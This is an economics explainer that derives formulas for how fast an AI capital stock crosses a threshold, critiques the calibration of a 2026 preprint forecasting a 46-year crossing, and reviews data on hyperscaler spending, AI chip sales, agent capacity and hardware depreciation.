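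*Measuring Capital and Multi-factor Productivity* (Pionnier, Zinni and Baret, 2023) gives the usual defence of applying a constant depreciation rate to machines that work until they fail. Machines bought together leave service at different ages, and the combined value of a large group tends to decline at a roughly constant percentage rate even if no single machine's value does. AI hardware may fit this pattern less well, since companies buy huge numbers of similar chips at about the same time. If every chip lasted exactly six years, the stock under constant investment would reach its ceiling of six years' purchases after six years. With δ = 1/6, it would approach the same ceiling gradually.

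### Investment that grows

Suppose instead that investment starts at I0 and grows at a constant rate g, so that

dM/dt = I0 × e^(gt) − δM

A reasonable guess is that the stock can grow in step with investment. Write such a stock as m × e^(gt), where m is a number still to be found. Since it grows at rate g, it gains g × m × e^(gt) a year. Putting this into the equation and cancelling e^(gt) from every term gives

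gm = I0 − δm, so m = I0/(g + δ)

The actual stock may start above or below m. But actual and steady stocks receive the same purchases, so the difference between them changes only through depreciation and shrinks at rate δ. Adding the two parts gives the full solution:

M(t) = [I0/(g + δ)] × e^(gt) + [M0 − I0/(g + δ)] × e^(−δt)

The first part grows for as long as investment does, and the second fades away. If g is zero, this becomes the constant-investment solution.

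If the stock already equals I0/(g + δ), the second part is zero and the stock is simply M0 × e^(gt). It reaches the threshold when e^(gt*) = M*/M0, which means

t* = ln(M*/M0)/g

At a continuous growth rate of 4% a year, a sixfold rise takes 1.79/0.04 = 44.8 years. At 20%, it takes about 9 years. If the 4% is an annual percentage instead of a continuous rate, the rise takes 45.7 years.

There is no minimum investment in this case, because the ceiling I/δ rises at rate g and eventually passes any threshold. For example, if depreciation is 4%, a constant investment of 0.0931 a year never brings the stock to the threshold. If investment starts at 0.0931 and grows by 1% a year, the stock crosses after 53 years. The stock is certain to cross if investment keeps growing, but spending may level off first.

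### Why depreciation drops out

The steady-path formula contains no δ because it starts from a known stock growing at a known rate, and that rate, I/M − δ, already accounts for depreciation. If two industries have the same stock and the same growth rate, the one with higher depreciation must be buying more machines, and its extra purchases exactly replace its extra losses.

Depreciation matters again if the level of spending is also known. In the next table, the stock starts at 0.5 and investment grows by 4% a year in every case.

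| Investment in the first year | Crossing date at 2% depreciation | Crossing date at 20% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 44.8 years | 79.5 years |
| 0.12 | 17.7 years | 44.8 years |
| 0.30 | 7.9 years | 22.0 years |

In both entries of 44.8 years, the stock grows at a steady 4%. A stock of 0.5 needs investment of 0.03 a year to grow at that rate if depreciation is 2%, and 0.12 a year if depreciation is 20%. Along any row, where spending is fixed, higher depreciation delays the crossing by many years.

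In the top right entry, with investment of 0.03 and depreciation of 20%, the stock shrinks from 0.5 to 0.24 over the first 11 years and takes until about year 35 to return to 0.5. Hardly any of the original equipment survives to the crossing, so the date would have been almost the same if the industry had started with nothing.

Official statistics show a version of the same effect. Pionnier and colleagues recalculated the US private capital stock with the depreciation rates that other rich countries use, most of which are higher than the US rates. The estimated stock was up to a third smaller, but its average growth from 1998 to 2019 hardly changed. Higher depreciation did reduce growth around the 2008 financial crisis, when investment was low.

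### When nobody has measured the stock

Companies and governments usually know their spending better than their stock. The steady path supplies an estimate, M0 = I0/(g + δ), and Berlemann and Wesselhöft (2017), in *Aggregate Capital Stock Estimations for 122 Countries*, use this rule to start their capital series. Substituting it into the steady-path formula gives

t* = ln[M* × (g + δ)/I0]/g

The crossing date now depends on δ again, because higher depreciation implies that less of the past spending remains. With I0 = 0.03 and g = 4%, raising depreciation from 2% to 20% lowers the estimated starting stock from 0.5 to 0.125 and delays the crossing from 44.8 to 79.5 years.

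The rule can go badly wrong if growth has changed. Pionnier and colleagues tested it by pretending that US investment data began in 1995. The estimated stock of buildings and other structures was 26 times the official figure, because the growth rate they projected backwards was far too low, which implied enormous purchases in earlier decades. The estimate for computers, software and similar assets was only 1.2 times the official figure. Old purchases matter less for these assets because about 16% of their 1995 stock was still in use ten years later, compared with 73% of structures.

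The short life of AI hardware limits this error, but an investment boom makes it larger. Suppose annual AI investment has grown at 60% a year, is now $100 billion, and will grow at 10% from now on, with depreciation at 20%. Using the past growth rate gives a current stock of 100/(0.6 + 0.2) = $125 billion, while mistakenly using the future rate gives 100/(0.1 + 0.2) = $333 billion. The past rate should therefore be used to estimate today's stock, and the future rate to calculate the crossing date. Because the $125 billion stock is below its new steady path, calculating that date requires the full solution.

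### Investment as a share of output

Growth models rarely specify investment directly. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* makes it the product of three quantities:

I = ξ × s × Y

Y is the economy's output, s is the share of output spent on AI, and ξ is the fraction of that spending that becomes usable capital. The calibration sets s at 2% and ξ at 0.5, assuming that half the money goes on implementation, training overhead and fitting AI into existing organisations. Therefore, 1% of output becomes AI capital each year.

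If none of the three changes, investment is constant and the minimum investment becomes a minimum share of output:

s > δM*/(ξY)

With output worth 9.31 million units of AI capital a year, these values of s and ξ give the same investment as before, 0.0931. The minimum share is 1.3% when depreciation is 2%, 1.9% when it is 3%, and 2.6% when it is 4%, so a share of 2% is too low if depreciation is 4%.

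If output grows while s and ξ stay fixed, investment grows at the same rate. At 3% growth a year, with the stock keeping pace, a sixfold rise takes 60 years. If the share going to AI also rises, its growth rate adds to that of output, so a share that rises by 5% a year brings investment growth to 8% a year and shortens the time to 22 years.

The share cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise only temporarily. Starting from 2% and growing at 20% a year, it would reach that limit in less than 20 years. The usable fraction ξ has the same limit. In the long run, then, spending can keep growing only if output grows.

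Erdil and Besiroglu model construction delays by having actual investment close a constant fraction, η, of the gap to planned spending each year. If planned spending S grows at rate g, actual investment settles at S × η/(η + g), by the same steps that gave m. With η = 0.5 and g = 4%, actual investment is about 7% below planned spending, and the crossing comes about two years later than a calculation from planned spending gives. The delays don't change the growth rate, so a calculation that starts from a measured stock on its steady path needs no correction.

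### Cheaper hardware and more efficient AI workers

A constant budget buys more AI capital each year if hardware gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for digital workers divides spending by c, the cost of one worker. If spending grows at 4% and c falls at 25%, the number of workers added each year grows at 29%, because e^(0.04t) divided by e^(−0.25t) is e^(0.29t).

This follows from the general rule that when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The rule is exact for continuous rates but approximate for annual percentages. Increases of 4% and 30% a year combine to 35.2% (1.04 × 1.30 = 1.352), slightly more than the 34% given by adding them. Multiplying the annual factors is safer when growth is very fast, as in the earlier example of AI research effort that grows 25-fold a year.

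Better software also adds to growth, by raising efficiency, q, rather than the stock, M. AI research labour is qM, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of q and M. The proofs for *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* also use this sum. A software update can run on every existing chip, so doubling q doubles AI research labour at once. If new chips become twice as powerful for the same price, only the annual additions to M double, and the total catches up over several years as the company replaces its old chips.

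The next table adds up four made-up growth rates. It assumes that each quantity is already on its steady path and has to rise sixfold.

| Growth included | Total rate | Quantity that has to rise sixfold | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (3%) | 3% | spending | 59.7 years |
| Rising share for AI (5%) | 8% | spending | 22.4 years |
| More computing power per dollar (25%) | 33% | computing power | 5.4 years |
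| Better software (40%) | 73% | AI research labour | 2.5 years |

The time falls from 60 years to 2.5 partly because the target changes from a sixfold rise in spending to a sixfold rise in AI research labour, which is much easier to reach. A threshold estimated in dollars or chips cannot be used as a threshold in worker equivalents just because the growth rate is available.

The choice of unit also affects depreciation, and mixing units can lead to counting falling prices twice. Suppose an industry spends a constant $100 billion a year while the price of computing power falls at 25% a year and 10% of its chips fail or retire each year. Measured in computing power, purchases grow at 25%, depreciation is 10%, and the stock eventually grows at 25% a year, enough for a sixfold rise in about seven years. Measured at current prices, the surviving chips also lose value as new ones get cheaper, so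 depreciation is 35% and the stock settles at 100/0.35 = $286 billion. The same data centres would therefore eventually cross any threshold stated in computing power but never reach one of $500 billion.

### A recipe for t*

The following steps work for any model in which investment does not respond to AI's success.

1. Choose one unit and express M0, M* and δ in it. For a stock at current prices, depreciation includes the loss of value as new equipment gets cheaper. For a stock in computing power, it does not.
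2. Check that M* is above M0. If it is not, the steady-path formula gives a negative date, which means that the crossing has already happened. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) allows for this case when it converts a level of AI capability into a date, since AI may already be cheaper than a worker's wage when the calculation begins.
3. Convert annual percentages to continuous rates. Growth of 30% a year becomes ln(1.30) = 26%, and an annual loss of 20% becomes 22%.
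4. Add the growth rates of everything that multiplies purchases, such as output, the share spent on AI and the amount of hardware per dollar. The total is g.
5. If g is zero, compare I with δM*. If I is larger, use the constant-investment formula. Otherwise the stock never reaches the threshold.
6. If g is positive, compare I0/(g + δ) with M0. If they are about equal, t* = ln(M*/M0)/g. If they differ, put successive values of t into the full solution until M(t) reaches M*. When the crossing is more than about three average lifetimes away, ln[M* × (g + δ)/I0]/g is usually close enough.
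7. If the threshold refers to AI research labour, multiply M(t) by efficiency before comparing it with the threshold. On a steady path, this means adding the growth rate of q to g.
8. If any rate changes over time, work year by year: add purchases, subtract losses and stop when the stock passes M*. This is often necessary, since depreciation rates drift. Berlemann and Wesselhöft estimate that the rate for US private business assets rose from 6.0% in 1950 to 8.8% in 2014. If the law of motion itself changes at some level of capital, as in Sriket's model of automation, calculate the time to that level first and start again from there with the new equation.

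## Where does one published estimate of 46 years come from?

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a 2026 preprint on Research Square, estimates that AI capital will reach a critical mass in about 2071, 46 years after the model's start in 2025. This critical mass, M*, is the stock of AI capital at which each unit becomes fully productive in research. The modellers chose M* so that the crossing would come after about 46 years, so the date is as much an input as a result.

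### The model and its numbers

In the model, knowledge raises output, a fixed share of output pays for AI capital, and AI capital adds to the research effort that produces knowledge. Each year 1% of output, Y, becomes AI capital and 2% of the existing stock wears out:

dM/dt = 0.5 × 0.02 × Y − 0.02 × M

The same spending adds to accumulated computing power, C, which slightly raises the efficiency of AI capital. Human researchers supply the rest of the effort, and their number grows by 1% a year.

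Some of the numbers are targets, meaning results that the modellers wanted the model to produce. They adjusted four parameters until it did.

| Quantity | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output spent on AI | 2% | taken from outside estimates |
| Starting AI capital, M0 | 0.5 million units | choice of scale |
| AI's starting share of research | 41% | target |
| Starting growth of productivity | 4.6% a year | target |
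| Crossing date | 45–47 years | target |
| Growth after 80 years | 5.8–6.1% a year | target |
| Stock threshold, M* | 3 million units | adjusted |
| Full efficiency, q̄ | 1 researcher per unit | adjusted |
| Spending that becomes capital, ξ | 50% | adjusted |
| Depreciation, δ | 2% a year | adjusted |

AI capital rises from 0.5 million units to about 1.2 million in 2050, 3 million in 2071 and 20 million after 80 years. Its growth up to the crossing averages 3.9% a year. The formula for steadily growing investment comes close to this path. If companies add 0.025 million units in the first year, and purchases then rise with output at 4.1% a year (the average rate implied by the preprint's results for 2050), the stock reaches 3 million after 48 years. The crossing comes a little earlier in the full model because growth picks up after 2050.

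Simulated productivity growth starts at 4.6%, is 4.2% in 2050 and reaches 5.8% after 80 years. The preprint presents the 4.2% as a marked acceleration from a pre-AI trend of about 1%. But all of that acceleration comes from the starting rate, which the modellers set themselves. They describe this rate as a way to capture the effect of recent AI and acknowledge that it is not an observed statistic.

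### The date as a calibration target

The preprint attributes its target of 45 to 47 years for the crossing date to unnamed "projection models", and its methods description says that this target determines M*. But elsewhere the modellers write that they did not target the crossing date and that it arises from the calibrated model. They also count the simulated date of 46.0 years as part of an "excellent model fit".

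A good fit was almost guaranteed because the starting values of AI capital and computing power only set the scale, leaving four real targets for four adjustable parameters.

Changing an input shows how little the model contributes to the date. If output grew by 2% a year instead of 4.1%, AI capital would reach only 1.5 million units after 46 years and would take about 79 years to reach 3 million. But a modeller who kept the target of 46 years would lower M* to 1.5 million, and the model would give 46 years again. At the original growth rate, the model would fit a target of 20 years equally well with an M* of about 1 million, and a target of 60 years with an M* of about 5 million.

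Economists often choose a parameter so that a model matches a known fact, such as capital's share of income. This is legitimate, and they can then use the model to predict something else. The circularity here comes from matching the model to a number nobody has observed and then treating that number as a prediction.

### Why earlier data cannot locate M*

The modellers had little choice but to bring in a date from outside. Below the threshold, the efficiency of AI capital is

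q = (q̄/M*) × C^b × M

so q̄ and M* affect research only through their ratio. Suppose one economy has the published values, and in another both are half as large. AI does exactly the same amount of research in the two economies until the stock reaches 1.5 million units, after about 30 years. In the second economy, efficiency then stops rising with the stock. In the first, it continues to climb until year 46.

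Before year 30, these economies are indistinguishable by any measurement of research, growth or AI's share of the work, yet their crossing dates differ by 16 years. The economy that crosses earlier ends up with less productive AI, because its AI capital levels off at half the efficiency of the other's. An early crossing date in this model therefore doesn't necessarily indicate rapid AI progress.

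### A starting point at odds with its own history

The preprint sets the starting stock at 0.5 million units "without loss of generality". The number itself is only a choice of scale, but the size of the stock relative to the economy matters a great deal, because it determines how quickly purchases can enlarge the stock.

In the simulation, first-year purchases are about 5% of the stock and 1% of output, so the stock must be worth about 20% of a year's output. For an economy the size of the United States, that is nearly $6 trillion. An economy would own roughly that much if it had always spent 2% of its output on AI. But the preprint's own figures for AI investment rise from 0.5% of output in 2020 to 2% in 2024. Extending that trend backwards and counting half the spending as capital gives a stock worth only about 3% of a year's output.

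How much the smaller starting stock changes the date depends on what M* means. If M* is six times the actual stock, the smaller stock reaches it in about 13 years with the same spending. If M* is a fixed 3 million units, worth 120% of today's annual output, the crossing takes about 49 years and the smaller starting stock hardly changes the date. The preprint gives no independent reason to prefer either reading, since M* was derived from the date.

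The modellers also ran the model backwards to 2020 and compared the results with benchmarks they assembled from aggregate data and proxies. The results for 2024 are all within 10% of the benchmarks, but they are not continuous with the forecast, which begins in 2025.

| Quantity | Backward run | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 1.0% in 2024 | 4.6% at the start |
| AI's contribution to effective research labour | 2.1% in 2024 | 41% at the start |
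| Growth of accumulated computing power | 48% a year, 2020–2024 | 5% a year, to 2050 |

The modellers describe the 41% as an implied share for highly specialised fields, which may explain part of the gap. But then the 41% cannot also be AI's share of research in an equation for the whole economy. If AI started at 2.1% and its research labour grew as fast as in the forecast, it would do about 10% of research in 2050, compared with the published 77%.

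### Error bands and scenarios

The preprint gives a spread of about ±8 years around the date. A bootstrap usually estimates uncertainty by resampling data, but the modellers had almost none, so they altered each target at random, assuming an error of 10%, and readjusted the parameters. They did this 500 times, then drew 500 new sets of parameters from the resulting ranges and simulated each one.

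An error of 10% on 46 years is a standard deviation of 4.6 years, or about ±9 years at 95% confidence. The preprint does not define its ±8 years, but that range is close to what the assumed 10% error would produce. Assuming a 20% error would have roughly doubled the range. The range also leaves out the possibility that no such threshold exists.

The alternative scenarios cover a wider range:

| | Conservative | Baseline | Optimistic |
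|---|---|---|---|
| Compute exponent, b | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Full efficiency, q̄ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| M*, millions of units | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| AI share of research in 2050 | 47% | 77% | 91% |
| Productivity growth in 2050 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Crossing date | 68 years | 46 years | 31 years |

About half of the 37-year range comes directly from changing M*. On the baseline path, AI capital reaches 2 million units after about 37 years and 5 million after about 55. The rest comes from faster or slower growth.

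The preprint overstates how conservative its conservative scenario is by describing it as pessimistic about all key parameters. The scenario's compute exponent of 0.06 is close to the modellers' estimate of 0.064. They adopt that estimate as the baseline in one passage but use 0.08 in others. More importantly, spending stays at 2% of output and depreciation at 2% a year in every scenario. The modellers consider this depreciation rate consistent with "rapid technological turnover", although it implies that AI capital lasts 50 years on average. If depreciation were 20% a year and spending followed the same path, the stock would take more than 80 years to reach 3 million units.

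### The sensitivity tables

The preprint's sensitivity tables show effects on growth. The preprint reports a separate effect on the crossing date only for the compute exponent. Varying that exponent from 0.01 to 0.15 moves the date by just 1.5 years. The next table gives the percentage change in productivity growth when each parameter rises by 1%.

| Parameter | Effect in 2050 | Effect after 80 years |
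|---|---|---|
| Spending that becomes capital, ξ | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Knowledge spillover, φ | +0.43 | +0.48 |
| Research returns, λ | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Full efficiency, q̄ | +0.31 | +0.68 |
| Stock threshold, M* | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Depreciation, δ | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Compute exponent, b | −0.03 | +0.03 |

For example, if 40% of AI spending became capital instead of 50%, growth in 2050 would be about 3.8% instead of 4.2%.

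Some of these figures cannot be right. In 2050 the stock is well below M*, so q̄ and M* matter only through their ratio, and their effects should be almost equal and opposite, but in the table they are +0.31 and −0.23. The modellers also suggest that M* has an effect in 2050 because many simulations are close to the threshold by then, but very few could be with a stock of 1.2 million units and a threshold of 3 million.

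The negative effect of research returns is also suspicious, because a higher λ means that additional researchers add more. The choice of units is probably the cause. A human research workforce of 0.1 million, growing by 1% a year, reproduces both published AI shares, 41% at the start and 77% in 2050. Total research effort, in millions, is then 0.17 at the start and 0.57 in 2050. Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so a higher λ reduces the flow of ideas. If the modellers had counted researchers in thousands, the effect would probably have been positive.

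A note to one table gives the effect of the compute exponent, b, as +0.81 after 80 years, but the other table gives +0.03, and the text assigns +0.81 to year 200. A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. Accumulated computing power is about 5.5 after 80 years, so a 1% rise in b raises efficiency by 0.08 × ln 5.5 = 0.14%. With λ = 0.5, that raises the flow of ideas by at most 0.07%. Even in year 200, when computing power is about 50, the direct effect on that flow is only 0.16%.

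### Crossing M* is not crossing ψ*

In the preprint's proofs, growth accelerates without limit only if AI's share of research passes the share threshold ψ*, which is about 93% for the baseline parameters. Reaching M* does not by itself cause this acceleration.

In the baseline, the two crossings happen to fall close together. With the workforce that reproduces the published shares, AI's share of research reaches 93% after about 41 years and 95% when the stock reaches M*. If AI started at 2.1% of research and its labour grew at the same pace, its share would be only about 37% when the stock reached M*. AI capital would then be fully efficient, but runaway growth would still be far off.

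The calibration appendix nevertheless states that diminishing returns prevent explosive growth in this model. By the proofs' own condition, the baseline simulation enters the explosive region in the 2060s or 2070s. The acceleration is so weak at first that it would be easy to miss, and here the extra division by 1 − φ in the published growth equation matters. When AI does all the research, the equation reduces to

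dg/dt = κ × g²

which gives an infinite growth rate after 1/(κg) years. With φ = 0.5, the extra division doubles κ from 0.04 to 0.08. Starting from growth of 5.8% a year, the finite-time blow-up comes after about 216 years with the division and 431 years without it. Another step in the proofs, which allows computing power to lag behind knowledge, gives about 448 years.

The proofs also use different parameters in an argument for subsidising AI research, where φ is 0.9 and depreciation is 10%. With that φ, ψ* would be about 19%, and the model's AI would be past it from the start.

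A further proof correctly states that ψ* should be higher when human and AI researchers are imperfect substitutes, but its formula gives a lower value. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the formula squares the original threshold, reducing it from 93% to 86%. The error comes from treating AI's share of all researchers as the ratio of AI labour to the combined output of human and AI researchers. Correcting this gives a threshold of about 99.4%.

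Limited energy could stop the explosion. If the energy supply grows by 3% a year and computers stop becoming more energy-efficient, the proofs show that long-run knowledge growth cannot exceed 3.24% a year. The calibrated path leaves energy out and has knowledge growing by 5.8% a year. Knowledge could sustain that growth under the energy limit only if computers kept becoming about 2.4% more energy-efficient each year.

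### What holds up

Despite these errors, the mechanism is explicit enough that a reader can rebuild the path of AI capital with a short formula and try other assumptions. That is an advantage over forecasts that give a date without a calculation.

The preprint lists two of its main weaknesses among its limitations. Thresholds like M* may not exist, and the share of output spent on AI follows a path fixed in advance. The model therefore includes the economic feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe, but only at the preset share, so companies do not invest a larger fraction of output in response to AI's success.

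The modellers regard their projections as conservative for this reason. The omission does tend to make the date too late, but the model also leaves out regulation and slow adoption by organisations, which could make the date too early. A stock that grows by 3.9% a year does take 46 years to increase sixfold, but the preprint offers no independent evidence that sixfold is the right multiple.

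## How fast is AI capital growing, and how fast does it wear out?

AI capital is growing much faster than the roughly 3.9% a year in the model behind the 46-year estimate. In the year to mid-2026, the total computing power of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold, and their capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) rose 4.6-fold. Depreciation is harder to pin down, with defensible rates ranging from about 2% to 33% a year depending on the unit of measurement and how fast purchases are growing.

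### Spending by the largest companies

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the five companies' capital expenditure from financial reports and forecasts.

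The last two columns below apply the law of motion of capital to their figures, using Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate of 25% a year and starting stock of $620 billion. Spending of $155 billion a year would keep that stock constant.

| Year | Capital expenditure, $ billions | Growth of spending | Stock at year-end, $ billions | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | | 620 | |
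| 2023 | 150 | −3% | 615 | −1% |
| 2024 | 226 | 51% | 687 | 12% |
| 2025 | 381 | 69% | 896 | 30% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 98% | 1,427 | 59% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 44% | 2,161 | 51% |

The figures for 2026 come mostly from the companies' own forecasts. The companies spent about $149 billion in the first quarter, so to reach $755 billion for the year they had to average about $202 billion a quarter over the rest of it. No company has published a forecast for 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from signed contracts, data-centre leases and recent growth.

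The 98% rise in 2026 is partly due to mismatched accounting periods. For Microsoft and Oracle, the 2025 row covers financial years that ended in mid-2025, while the 2026 row covers roughly the calendar year. Quarterly figures in the same paper imply that the two companies spent about $117 billion in calendar 2025, compared with the $86 billion in the table. With that correction, total spending rises by about 83% in 2026.

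The totals also include some things that are not AI capital, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out smaller builders of data centres. Five of those, including Elon Musk's xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, spent about $41 billion in 2025.

The five largest companies' spending rises from 0.6% of US output in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The comparison is approximate because the companies also build abroad. The 46-year model assumes that an economy spends 2% of its output on AI, which is close to the current level. But it wrongly holds that share constant from 2025 on, when the actual share was doubling within a year.

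### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use spending on AI capital to infer what managers believe about AI. In their model, the most profitable amount of AI capital is proportional to the AI sector's productivity. So if managers want x times as much AI capital as before, they must believe that productivity has risen x-fold.

To find x, they treat the expansion as if it had happened all at once in 2024. The companies would then have three bills to pay over the four years to 2027, in billions of dollars:

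- 155 to replace the first year's losses on the old stock
- 620 × (x − 1) to enlarge the stock
- 3 × 0.25 × 620 × x to replace three years of losses on the larger stock

Actual and projected spending over those years adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives an x of about 2.7. With depreciation at 15%, x is 2.2.

The real build-up happens later than this simplification assumes, so less of the new equipment has worn out by 2027. In the year-by-year table, the stock ends 2027 at 3.5 times its 2022 level. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that later spending would imply a larger rise in productivity.

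The inference shows what managers expect, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter raise the possibility of a bubble like the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Companies may also be overspending because each hopes to win the same customers. Calculated separately for each company, as if each expected to be the only survivor, the implied rise in productivity ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion consists of forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027, so the result would be considerably lower if companies scaled back their plans.

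### Sales of computing power and the stock of it

Dollars are a poor guide to how much work the hardware can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead counts chips in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

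The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the first ChatGPT boom coincided with the launch of the H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. By contrast, the computing power of the Google chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

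The stock can grow faster or slower than sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of the year before. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, so a tripling means that about 13.3 million of them were sold that year. The table extends these figures, assuming that sales grow 2.5-fold a year and no chips are retired.

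| Year | Sales, millions of H100-equivalents | Stock at year-end, millions | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold |

The stock's growth approaches 2.5-fold because recent purchases come to make up most of it. If sales stopped growing after 2026, the stock would still grow by 63% in 2027.

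Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if the delay is two quarters, or 16 million if it is one quarter. A constant delay lowers the amount in use but does not change its growth rate.

### Capacity to run agents

The 4.6-fold figure, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), which compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request involves a stored context of about 262,000 tokens and 1,000 new ones. Peak speed matters less for this work than memory and the links between chips, both of which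 Nvidia improved in its recent Blackwell chips. Those chips supplied about 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak computing power.

This growth is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total stock grew 4.6-fold. If annual additions kept growing 3.3-fold, the stock would grow about 3.6-fold over the following year, and its annual growth would then approach 3.3-fold. The recent jump also came partly from an unusually large improvement between chip generations. By Epoch AI's index, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as its H200, but the next generation, Rubin, can serve only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

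The index measures potential output. When Epoch AI tested it on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output, as iXBT notes. A test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows a much larger gap between chip generations than the index does. It replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. A GB300 runs 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. This 41-fold difference depends heavily on the required speed, because a chip that just misses it is credited with almost no agents.

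For a model of AI research, agent capacity is the better measure of how many AI workers the hardware can run. Training and experiments depend more on raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. If the two are complementary inputs, the slower-growing one may limit the growth of research.

### Four kinds of depreciation

Published depreciation rates for AI hardware differ so much because they measure different things.

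**Physical failure.** A chip breaks and the owner does not repair it. Companies rarely publish failure rates for their whole fleets, so this is the least certain of the four rates. The failure rate matters little while purchases grow 2.5-fold a year. If 5% of chips failed each year, the stock would be about 5% smaller than without failures but would grow just as fast.

**Retirement** is when an owner switches off a working chip, usually because a newer one would make better use of the same space and electricity. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts and keeps them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Wachter and Wachter mention estimates of two to three years for chips under heavy use.

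Even if chips wear out quickly, retiring old ones removes little of the current stock, because few chips are old. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023 combined. Scrapping all of them would have reduced the total stock at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

The annual retirement rate follows from the life of a chip, L, and the continuous growth rate of purchases, g. The chips that retire today are those bought L years ago, when purchases were only e^(−gL) times as large. Dividing them by the stock, which consists of the last L years' purchases, gives

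retirement rate = g/(e^(gL) − 1)

| Annual growth of purchases | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 21% | 12% |
| 4% | 23% | 15% |
| none | 25% | 17% |

The 46-year model's depreciation rate of 2% is therefore about right for a stock of computing power that grows as fast as the real one. But the model's stock grows by only about 4% a year, and at that pace a four-year life means retiring 23% of the stock each year.

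**Loss of market value.** A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI (2026). If old chips sold for the same price per unit of performance as new ones, they would lose 33% of their value a year (1 − 1/1.49). But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over.

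Used chips can also gain value when computing power is scarce. According to Epoch AI, hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago. The 33% figure is therefore a reasonable long-run guide but does not describe 2026 well.

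Some studies of hardware measure change in orders of magnitude, which are easy to misread as percentages. A fall of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year is a loss of 28%, since 10^(−0.14) is 0.72, but it can be mistaken for a loss of 14% or 140%.

**Accounting life.** Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Microsoft and Alphabet moved from four years to six for servers around 2023, and Meta now uses five and a half. Amazon also reached six years but went back to five for some equipment in 2025, citing the faster development of AI. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the extensions cut annual depreciation expenses by more than $10 billion across the four companies. The extensions did not change the number of working chips. A six-year life means an annual expense of 17% of the original cost, compared with 25% for a four-year life.

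Wachter and Wachter base their 25% annual depreciation rate on a four-year life. As an alternative, they assume that a third of the cost of a new AI campus is buildings and power equipment, which lose 5% of their value a year, and that the rest is computing equipment, which loses 20%, for an average of 15%. But buildings last longer, so they make up more of the surviving stock than of new spending. In the steady state that Wachter and Wachter assume for 2022, buildings would be two thirds of the stock and the average loss would be 10% a year. The starting stock would then be $1,550 billion, rather than the $1,033 billion they calculate from the 15% rate.

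### Matching the rate to the unit

As in the recipe for the crossing date, the loss of market value should be counted only when the capital stock is measured at current prices. The measured growth rates of computing power and spending are consistent once gains in performance per dollar are taken into account. Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending on chips should grow by a factor of 2.5/1.49 = 1.68, or 68% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure has recently grown by about 70% a year.

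If AI capital is measured in computing power, subtracting the market value that old chips lose counts chip progress twice, because better chips both add more computing power and make old chips less valuable. For example, adding 33.3 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 20 million gives about 53 million. Taking 33% off the old stock first for lost market value gives only about 47 million, even though all the old chips still work.

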